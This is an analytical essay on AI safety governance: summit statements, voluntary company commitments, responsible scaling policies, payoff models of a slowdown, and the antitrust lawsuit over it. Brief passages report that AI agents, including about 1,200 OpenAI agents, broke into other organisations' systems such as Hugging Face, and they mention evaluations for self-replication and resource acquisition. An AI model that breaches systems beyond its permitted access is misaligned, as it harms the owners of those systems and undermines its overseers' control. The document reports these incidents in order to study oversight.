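Many companies signed partly because refusing would not have freed them from regulation. Putnam points out that people compare a deal with what happens without one, so they will accept a wider range of deals when the alternative is worse. Meta, which did not sign, still has to obey the AI Act and must show its compliance in other ways. Companies that sign get a clearer idea of what the Commission will accept. Chairs of talks between governments rarely have such a law behind them, so even a chair as respected as Bengio could not expect the same result at a summit.

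### Paris, February 2025

France drafted its summit statement while Joe Biden was president, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the summit opened on 10 February 2025. By then he had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety. The range of terms the United States would accept had shrunk, as in the second row of the table, and the French had little time to find out by how much.

The statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe, and sustainable for people and the planet. It also covered the digital divide, jobs and energy use. The United States gave no detailed reason for refusing to sign, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also warned governments against working on AI with authoritarian states, and China was one of the signatories.

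Britain gave different reasons. Its government said it agreed with much of the statement but found it unclear about global governance in practice and too weak on national security. Many observers suspected that Britain did not want to annoy the new American administration, but British officials denied this. Shorter, milder wording might have suited the Americans, but Britain said it wanted more on security. A chair can't settle a disagreement about which subjects a text should cover by making the text stricter or weaker.

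French officials could have cut the statement until the Americans accepted it, or postponed it. Instead, they published it with about 60 signatories (last row of the table), but without the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers. President Emmanuel Macron was also using the summit to attract investment, and announced €109 billion for AI in France. A host with several aims has less reason to hold up an event for one text.

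### Geneva, November 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons, which grew out of Christof Heyns's 2013 report, failed for another reason. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador who had chaired the expert group since 2024, had a single draft, known to delegates as the rolling text. He had every power that Tallberg describes, but any government could still block an agreement.

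Before the November 2026 conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* said most countries supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. After a week, the delegates agreed only to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026.

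Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that others might focus on what it lacked. Keeping the United States and Russia in the talks has some value, since they build many of these weapons. But with each year of delay, armed forces buy more of them and have more to give up. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

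Nakamitsu also urged governments to start work immediately on the strongest instrument they could get. One option is to leave the consensus forum, as Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, did over landmines. In 1996, after talks under the same weapons convention had produced only partial restrictions, he surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 governments signed, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The United States still used almost no such mines over the next two decades, but in 2024 it supplied some to Ukraine.

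## Getting companies to sign commitments to governments

A chief executive can commit a company quickly because no parliament has to ratify the promise. The board may have to approve it, and a large investor may object, but most companies can decide within days. Six American companies and the White House settled the text of their AI accord in about a week, while governments have been arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014.

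A company's circumstances can also change soon after it signs. In November 2023, four months after OpenAI signed its first safety commitments at the White House, its board dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Inflection, a start-up that signed the same text, lost its chief executive and most of its employees to Microsoft the following March and stopped competing to build the most advanced models. Nobody withdrew Inflection's promise, but little was left for it to cover. Putnam's two-level game therefore fits companies too, with directors, investors and engineers in place of senators, and they often give or refuse their consent only after the signing.

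Young's types of leadership still fit, with some adjustment. Company heads such as Dario Amodei have structural power, but governments also have structural power over companies because they can threaten to legislate. Political scientists call this threat the "shadow of hierarchy", and expect companies to promise more when they think refusing will lead to a law. An entrepreneurial leader may be a minister who brings the companies together, or a company head who has a stake in the terms. An intellectual leader does not need a position in a government or a company.

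### The first White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration wanted safety tests for powerful AI models but could not expect Congress to pass a law soon, so it asked companies for voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in July. In September Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, hosted eight more companies that made commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

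The companies promised to look for dangerous abilities in their models, such as hacking, self-replication or helping to make biological weapons. They also promised to share information about risks and attempts to get round their safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The promises applied only to future models more capable than any then available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out, so no company had to change a product it was already selling.

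The White House said at the time that it was preparing an executive order, which made the threat of regulation credible. Biden signed the order that October, and it required companies to report large training runs until Trump revoked it. But Biden could not make the companies' promises legally binding. In *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate*, published a year after the companies made those promises, Berkeley policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke said that without federal legislation, the best the country could do was demand that companies keep them.

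In 2025 a team that included Rishi Bommasani scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. A company that kept its promises without disclosing it would also have scored badly, but outsiders can't tell such a company from one that did nothing.

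### How one evaluator's idea reached Seoul

METR is a small American non-profit that tests whether AI models can do dangerous things by themselves. In 2023 it was still ARC Evals, a team led by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes within the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI and Anthropic had let the team test early models, partly to see whether a model could copy itself and acquire money and computers. But if a model had succeeded, no rule would have required the company to respond.

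ARC Evals proposed that each company adopt a "responsible scaling policy". The company would write down in advance which dangerous AI abilities its current safeguards could handle, and what would make it stop training or releasing models until the safeguards improved. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who worked on the idea, later called such promises "if-then commitments". People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same commitment, because a sceptic expects that the condition will never be met.

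| Date | Text | What it contains of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The first company policy of this kind, with stricter safeguards at each level of ability |
| October 2023 | British government paper on safety practices, published before Bletchley | "Responsible capability scaling", as the first practice on its list |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Risk scores above which OpenAI would not release a model or develop it further |
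| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels" that call for more safeguards |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | A promise by 16 companies to publish such thresholds |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | A duty on signatories of its safety chapter to write a framework and follow it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | A legal duty on the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it |

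There is much better evidence that METR influenced these texts than that the International Dialogues on AI Safety influenced any official text. The phrase was distinctive, and when Anthropic announced its policy it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The team was already testing the companies' models, and Barnes had former colleagues at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety policies could have taken many other forms, although companies might soon have written some anyway, and Anthropic took its system of levels from American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

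METR needed help to spread the idea of company safety policies. Anthropic gave its rivals an example to match, and British officials asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI says that one of the summits' original aims was to give companies a venue to present and improve such policies.

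Britain and South Korea got 16 companies to sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit they co-hosted in May 2024. The companies came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and included China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish how it measured the risks of its most capable models and the point at which it would consider a risk intolerable. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, stressed that the companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough. The White House commitments of 2023 did not include such a promise.

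The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their policies. Later that year, 20 companies had signed and METR counted 12 with published policies. xAI published a draft in time, missed its own May deadline for the final version and finished it in August. That month 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

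Each company also sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) finds that company policies firmly promise to withhold models that lack the required safeguards and name the bodies that decide. It also points to a clause in Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop training unilaterally when safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. In Liefferink and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had gone from a constructive pusher to a conditional one.

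The idea also became weaker as it became law. ARC Evals wanted companies to say when they would stop, but a developer can comply with California's law without promising that it would ever stop. Olson argues in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that governments could have done more at the Paris summit by turning the Bletchley and Seoul commitments into a requirement to test models before release and share the results. But by then the United States would not sign even a general statement.

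### An accord that a signatory drafted

The second Trump administration still wanted to see new models early. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test theirs before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked all developers for early access. It allowed the government 30 days for its voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

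Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, drafted the text that the White House adopted, though he was not among the company heads who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown that September. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the text to the state dinner for Xi Jinping, citing a person familiar with the matter. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the House speaker, and they discussed AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). He then talked to Jensen Huang about principles that the main companies could all accept before their next meeting with Trump, and sent a draft to other executives, whom Huang helped recruit.

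Zuckerberg sat next to the speaker and had a page of text ready within days. Huang was well placed to recruit because Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry and competes with few of its customers. Johnson had refused to recall the House that month, so a voluntary accord also gave him something to offer the members who wanted action. The story comes from unnamed sources, though, and makes Zuckerberg look good. Trump's staff had presumably been discussing something similar, since the meeting was already planned.

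Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four measures. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including the risk that a model accidentally gets into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an independent outsider should check the safeguards, and both should report to an independent board committee. The signatories will meet regularly to develop common standards.

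According to the blog AI Central, the text is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. "Should" describes good conduct without making a promise that a company could break, as "will" would have done. This wording probably made signing easier for Musk and Amodei, who agree about little, and for Nvidia, whose main business is chips.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD attended the meeting, but their companies did not sign, for reasons that are unclear. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, according to NDTV and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean he considered the job done. Trump mentioned a possible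 ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but gave no names.

### Macron's Paris text

In June 2026 Emmanuel Macron invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian. A few days earlier the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Macron urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. Sam Altman told the leaders that the world needed an international forum to set accepted standards for testing, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

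On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 people, some by video link, and ended the meeting with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed too. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. At least eight of the ten had been at the lunch in Évian. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, the safety laboratory that Yoshua Bengio founded.

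Governments and companies made promises to each other, unlike in the White House Accord, in which the government promised the companies nothing. Developers will publish the abilities, limits and known risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and build ways to interrupt a running model, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers. They will also clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, which gives companies the legal certainty they want. Both sides will work on a common way to evaluate risks, collect the non-sensitive results in a public repository, and warn one another about serious incidents.

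The French presidency called the declaration the first text to unite company commitments in support of a coordinated international response, although the Seoul commitments arguably did so earlier. Libnanews (2026) observed that the announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content, but he told Global News that such promises never work without regulators to follow them up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

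Many who attended did not sign. Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Risiken* does not list their countries among the signatories. Global News counts Japan as an endorser, but the Canadian government's list, which A Haber reproduces, does not include it. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which may explain her caution. The list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU's AI Act already binds several of the companies.

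Google and Meta stayed out as well, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House Accord and the Paris text. Both had backed a slowdown, and both had more need than most to reassure the public because they had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Macron could bring in companies that already wanted an international forum or were small enough to value a place beside heads of government. He had little to offer Google or Meta, and France could not regulate them as effectively as Washington or Brussels could.

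### Do executives write rules that favour them?

AI executives have asked for regulation since at least May 2023, when Altman proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to their own advantage. A company could do this by asking for strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or by offering weak rules of its own so that the government doesn't write stronger ones.

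AI Central argues that the White House Accord burdens the large laboratories' rivals. The Accord's four measures match what those laboratories already have, and one line allows the measures to be made law. Companies that release their models openly, or have fewer staff, would then have to set up the same measures from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has also described the laboratories' safety campaign as an attempt to keep competitors out.

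There is more evidence that companies have tried to weaken rules. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation. Politico described the shorter review period in Trump's June 2026 order as the industry's latest victory over heavier oversight. AI Central itself points out that the accord contains less than several signatories had requested that month. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have settled for one page of advice if they had wanted to crush small competitors.

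Defenders of the companies can point out that most proposals exempt small developers. Amodei's June plan covered only models above a threshold of computing power, and California's law puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The signatories' interests also conflict. Nvidia earns more when many companies buy chips, so it would lose if rules drove out all but a few of them. Microsoft and Amazon could easily have afforded the four measures but did not sign.

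A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it, so a legislator needs to know who would pay for it and who had a chance to comment on it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories asked Trump to publish the confidential framework under which his government reviews new models, and to develop it openly. While it stays confidential, smaller companies can't check whether its terms favour their larger rivals.

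On present evidence, the accord looks more like an attempt to head off regulation than one to burden competitors, since it places little burden on the signatories and none on anyone else. That assessment would change if Congress copied the four measures into law without exempting small developers.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still face legal action in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal law against deceiving consumers. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and could affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. So if a company advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one untested, the FTC could act even though no law requires the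 test.

The FTC usually settles such cases through a consent order, in which the company accepts specific duties, often for 20 years. Companies are rarely fined for a first offence, but they can be fined for breaking the order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of sharing information that it had told users they could keep private. Facebook accepted an order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The new settlement also required an independent privacy committee on the board and an outside assessor. Zuckerberg's accord has close equivalents of both. He may have borrowed them from the settlement, although banks have similar arrangements.

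Applying this law to AI safety promises is harder. A statement that companies "should" have an external auditor is not a claim that a particular company has one. Few customers choose a chatbot because its maker has a board committee, so the FTC might struggle to show that a broken promise was material. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mostly protects people who never use the product. A company can also openly change its future policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without deceiving anyone.

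According to AI Central, the FTC nevertheless said on 30 September, the day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over what they had disclosed about their agents and how they had contained them. It also planned to question METR, which had audited several of the incidents. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ferguson, who was at the White House lunch for the accord, distrusts the companies' safety campaign, so this president's FTC may be more willing to pursue them than another president's would be.

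California's SB 53 prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It also prohibits the largest developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety policies. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation without showing that any customer relied on the statement.

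Both laws give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, because a vague promise is hard to break. Mengesha proposes rewarding precision. Companies would file plans with a public authority, stating which events would make them act and what they would do. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Those with better plans could get access to public computing resources or become eligible for government contracts.

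## Getting rival companies to agree with one another

The White House Accord called for each company to supervise itself, but not for any of them to slow down. A company that thinks it should slow down usually wants its rivals to promise to do the same first, because they would win its customers if it slowed down alone.

### The payoffs of slowing down

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between racing to improve their models and slowing down to do more safety work. The table shows each company's rating of every outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's rating first.

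| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Companies A and B would both rather slow down together than race each other. But if B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A is therefore better off racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and each gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down isn't enough to solve it, because each company would gain by breaking its word.

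Anthropic has given a similar reason for not stopping alone. In June 2026 it wrote that a pause by one company would change which company led without creating the wider deliberation that was missing (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, adds that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and therefore conclude that it should keep going. A company that believes this would race even if it cared only about safety, so the real problem may be harder than the table suggests.

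Inspection by outsiders changes the payoffs. Suppose evaluators inside both companies have a 75 per cent chance of noticing that one company has broken the agreement early enough for the other to start racing too. A company caught cheating then gets 2 instead of 4, so cheating is worth 2.5 on average. The honest company gets an average of 1.75 instead of 1.

| With inspection | B slows down | B races |
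|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1.75, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1.75 | 2, 2 |

Slowing down is now A's best choice if B slows down, but racing is still its best choice if B races. Inspection therefore makes an agreement stable but does not bring it about. Each company still needs some confidence that the other will slow down, although with these numbers a chance of slightly more than one in three is enough. The inspectors also have to catch enough violations. If they caught only 40 per cent, cheating would be worth 3.2 on average and the agreement would collapse.

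The example leaves out any third company without inspectors. It also depends on evaluators recognising a violation, which is easier when the violation is a large training run than when it is a new algorithm that a few researchers develop on modest computers.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan begins with inspection. He wrote that companies and governments did not have to take its three steps strictly in order, and that some might be much harder than others.

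1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models.
2. Coordination among companies in democracies. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.
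3. Agreements with authoritarian governments. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with these governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that they comply.

A company head can take only the first step alone, as Amodei did for Anthropic, where evaluators had begun work by late November. The evaluators were to have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman's promise to do the same at OpenAI mattered because an agreement to slow down needs inspectors on both sides.

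The second step requires rival companies to take part, and probably a government too. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a capability checkpoint. If a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, it would have to pass alignment tests before its developer could continue. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

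The third step is for governments. Amodei thought the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be even harder. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

Critics object to who is proposing the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested slowing it. A leading company has less to fear from rules that keep every company in its current position. But the leader also gives up the chance to get further ahead, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei even though their companies were behind.

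Amodei says that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better safety practices, and that this works best when it leads the industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race, which is not worth it if its safety practices are inadequate anyway.

In September Amodei described the second step as companies coordinating with government support. By November, in his second essay, he described it as democratic governments and industry working together, and he wanted Congress to legislate both speed limits on self-improvement and the pacing of AI in general. The change may only reflect more time to work out the details, but by then a group of customers had sued his company over the first version.

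### What the companies have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum has avoided the hardest part of getting rival companies to agree. It doesn't require members to slow down or withhold models, so it has never had to punish a company for racing. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024, and in March 2025 the members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. A member that shares a way of detecting requests for help with biological weapons loses little and makes every other member's products safer.

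In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic's researchers found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI's researchers found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The researchers showed that a company would let a competitor publish unflattering findings about its products, though neither company had to delay anything as a result.

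Early in 2026 the two companies tried to turn this into a binding contract, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported in September. Lawyers had been finalising the terms, according to a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Each company would have had access to the other's commercially available models through their programming interface, and neither would have kept the other's data. The deal excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. Both companies declined to comment.

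Later accounts disagree about what happened to the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had killed it, while Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described talks still in progress. The best evidence is the original report in The Information, whose source knew about the negotiations but could not say whether the companies had finalised the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The outcome therefore remains unknown.

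Even a signed contract would probably not have prevented that incident. According to Holland & Knight, about 95 per cent of the roughly 1,200 agents involved were running an internal OpenAI research model, which Anthropic would have had no right to test. On 15 September Musk suggested that rival laboratories review one another's models before release. This would partly address the problem, but companies would have to show competitors their next products.

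The latest agreement is a joint statement on cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December 2026. While separately testing unreleased models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, withheld the methods, and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping with new attacks. Both promised that by mid-2027 they would move their own systems to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect.

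The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause and defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Keeping an attack secret while others repair their systems is normal practice in computer security, and neither company loses customers by doing so. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two could agree to hold back a profitable model.

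### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, which means the defendants can't justify them. One kind is an agreement to restrict output. If all the bakeries in a town agreed to bake less bread, they couldn't defend the agreement by arguing that their customers ate too much.

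A promise by several AI companies to develop or release models more slowly looks much like the bakeries' agreement. Customers would get less capable products than competition would have produced, perhaps at the same price. The companies can't use their good reasons for slowing down as a legal defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more, although better pay would arguably have improved their clients' defence.

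An AI company could reply that its case is different because a model that escapes control harms people who never bought it. Felstead thinks a court might for this reason be more lenient towards a pause that was tied to test results and monitored. He doubts this would reassure a company's chief lawyer, who must consider years of litigation and damages of three times the customers' loss.

The risk also depends on the design of the agreement. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal pact is the riskiest. The risk is intermediate if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the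 pauses. One company's failed test would still stop a competitor's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

The payoff tables suggest that notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pact work, but a plaintiff would also use these terms to prove that the pact exists. A vague understanding carries less legal risk but gives each company less reason to trust the others.

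### The September 2026 lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on a single claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to let them represent other subscribers, award triple damages and forbid the alleged agreement. They argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so the companies are overcharging if they slow those improvements and keep the price the same.

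According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together for safety, but not to one company doing so by itself.

The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies that day as acceptances. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Executives who openly raise a legal problem can help the other side's lawyers, but they would look far worse if they hid such discussions and a court found out.

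The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case is probably the evidence of an agreement. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", contained no commitment, and Altman's only specific commitment that day was to admit embedded evaluators, which each company can do without the others. The plaintiffs also concede that the slowdown had not yet affected any product. Their claim that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July is stronger. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The meetings were probably lawful if the participants discussed test methods, but the companies would have a serious legal problem if they discussed release dates or limits on training.

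No court had ruled on the main question by early December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send its part of the dispute to private arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The first case conference is due on 23 December.

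### What existing exemptions cover

Several American laws and policies protect some cooperation between competitors, but none clearly covers a privately agreed slowdown.

| Protection | What it could cover | Why it falls short for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, 1984 | Joint safety research, judged by the rule of reason; single damages if the companies notify the government | Does not cover most agreements that restrict members' other research |
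| Amendment to that act, 2004 | Bodies that write technical standards | Does not protect the companies that take part |
| Rules on sharing cyber threat information | Warnings about attacks and software flaws | Cover information, not limits on development |
| Right to petition the government | Jointly asking for a law, as employees did in *Pacing the Frontier* | Does not cover a private pact made while waiting for the law |
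| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Voluntary agreements that the president sponsors for national defence | The president has to start the process |

The last of these comes closest to the waiver Amodei wanted. The US government used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. But President Trump called the warnings behind the proposed slowdown a hoax, so he is unlikely to use it for that slowdown.

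Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A favourable reply reduces the risk of a federal case, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. In February 2026 the department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. A comment from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, welcomed more collaboration but listed restricted output and suppressed innovation among the harms to look for.

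Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model crossed a certain threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law and not conspiring with its rivals. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

The White House Accord's promise of regular meetings gives companies only a little protection from antitrust law. The text creates no new legal system (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*), and the president can't suspend the Sherman Act by signing voluntary principles. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune merely because federal officials knew of and tolerated their scheme.

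Trump's signature makes a federal lawsuit over the meetings less likely and gives the companies an innocent reason to meet. Lawyers will probably want an agenda, a record and an antitrust specialist at each meeting. The participants could then compare how they test models for hacking ability, but they should not discuss when their next models will be ready. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes companies that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables from companies that agree to slow down together.

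### Brokers below the top

Company heads announce agreements, but researchers, lawyers and policy staff do most of the work that makes them possible. The 2025 exchange of tests depended on researchers who could explain their methods to people at a rival company. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, both told TechCrunch that they wanted more such work. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of service. Zaremba said the two matters were unrelated, and the researchers kept communicating during the commercial dispute.

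These brokers take risks that a chief executive doesn't. Lehane's remark about working with rivals and the employees' July statement are now evidence in *Buist*. The plaintiffs sued only the companies, and prosecutors rarely bring criminal antitrust cases except over secret cartels, so a researcher who compares test methods with a competitor faces little risk of prison and a greater risk of losing their job.

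An evaluator such as METR, which works inside several companies, may learn secrets from all of them. It can help verify an agreement because it sees what the companies can't see about each other. But if it told Anthropic when OpenAI planned its next training run, a plaintiff could describe it as the go-between in a conspiracy. Evaluators could report only whether a company had kept its commitments, not what it planned to do next. They also depend on the companies for access, and they learn a great deal from conversations with staff.

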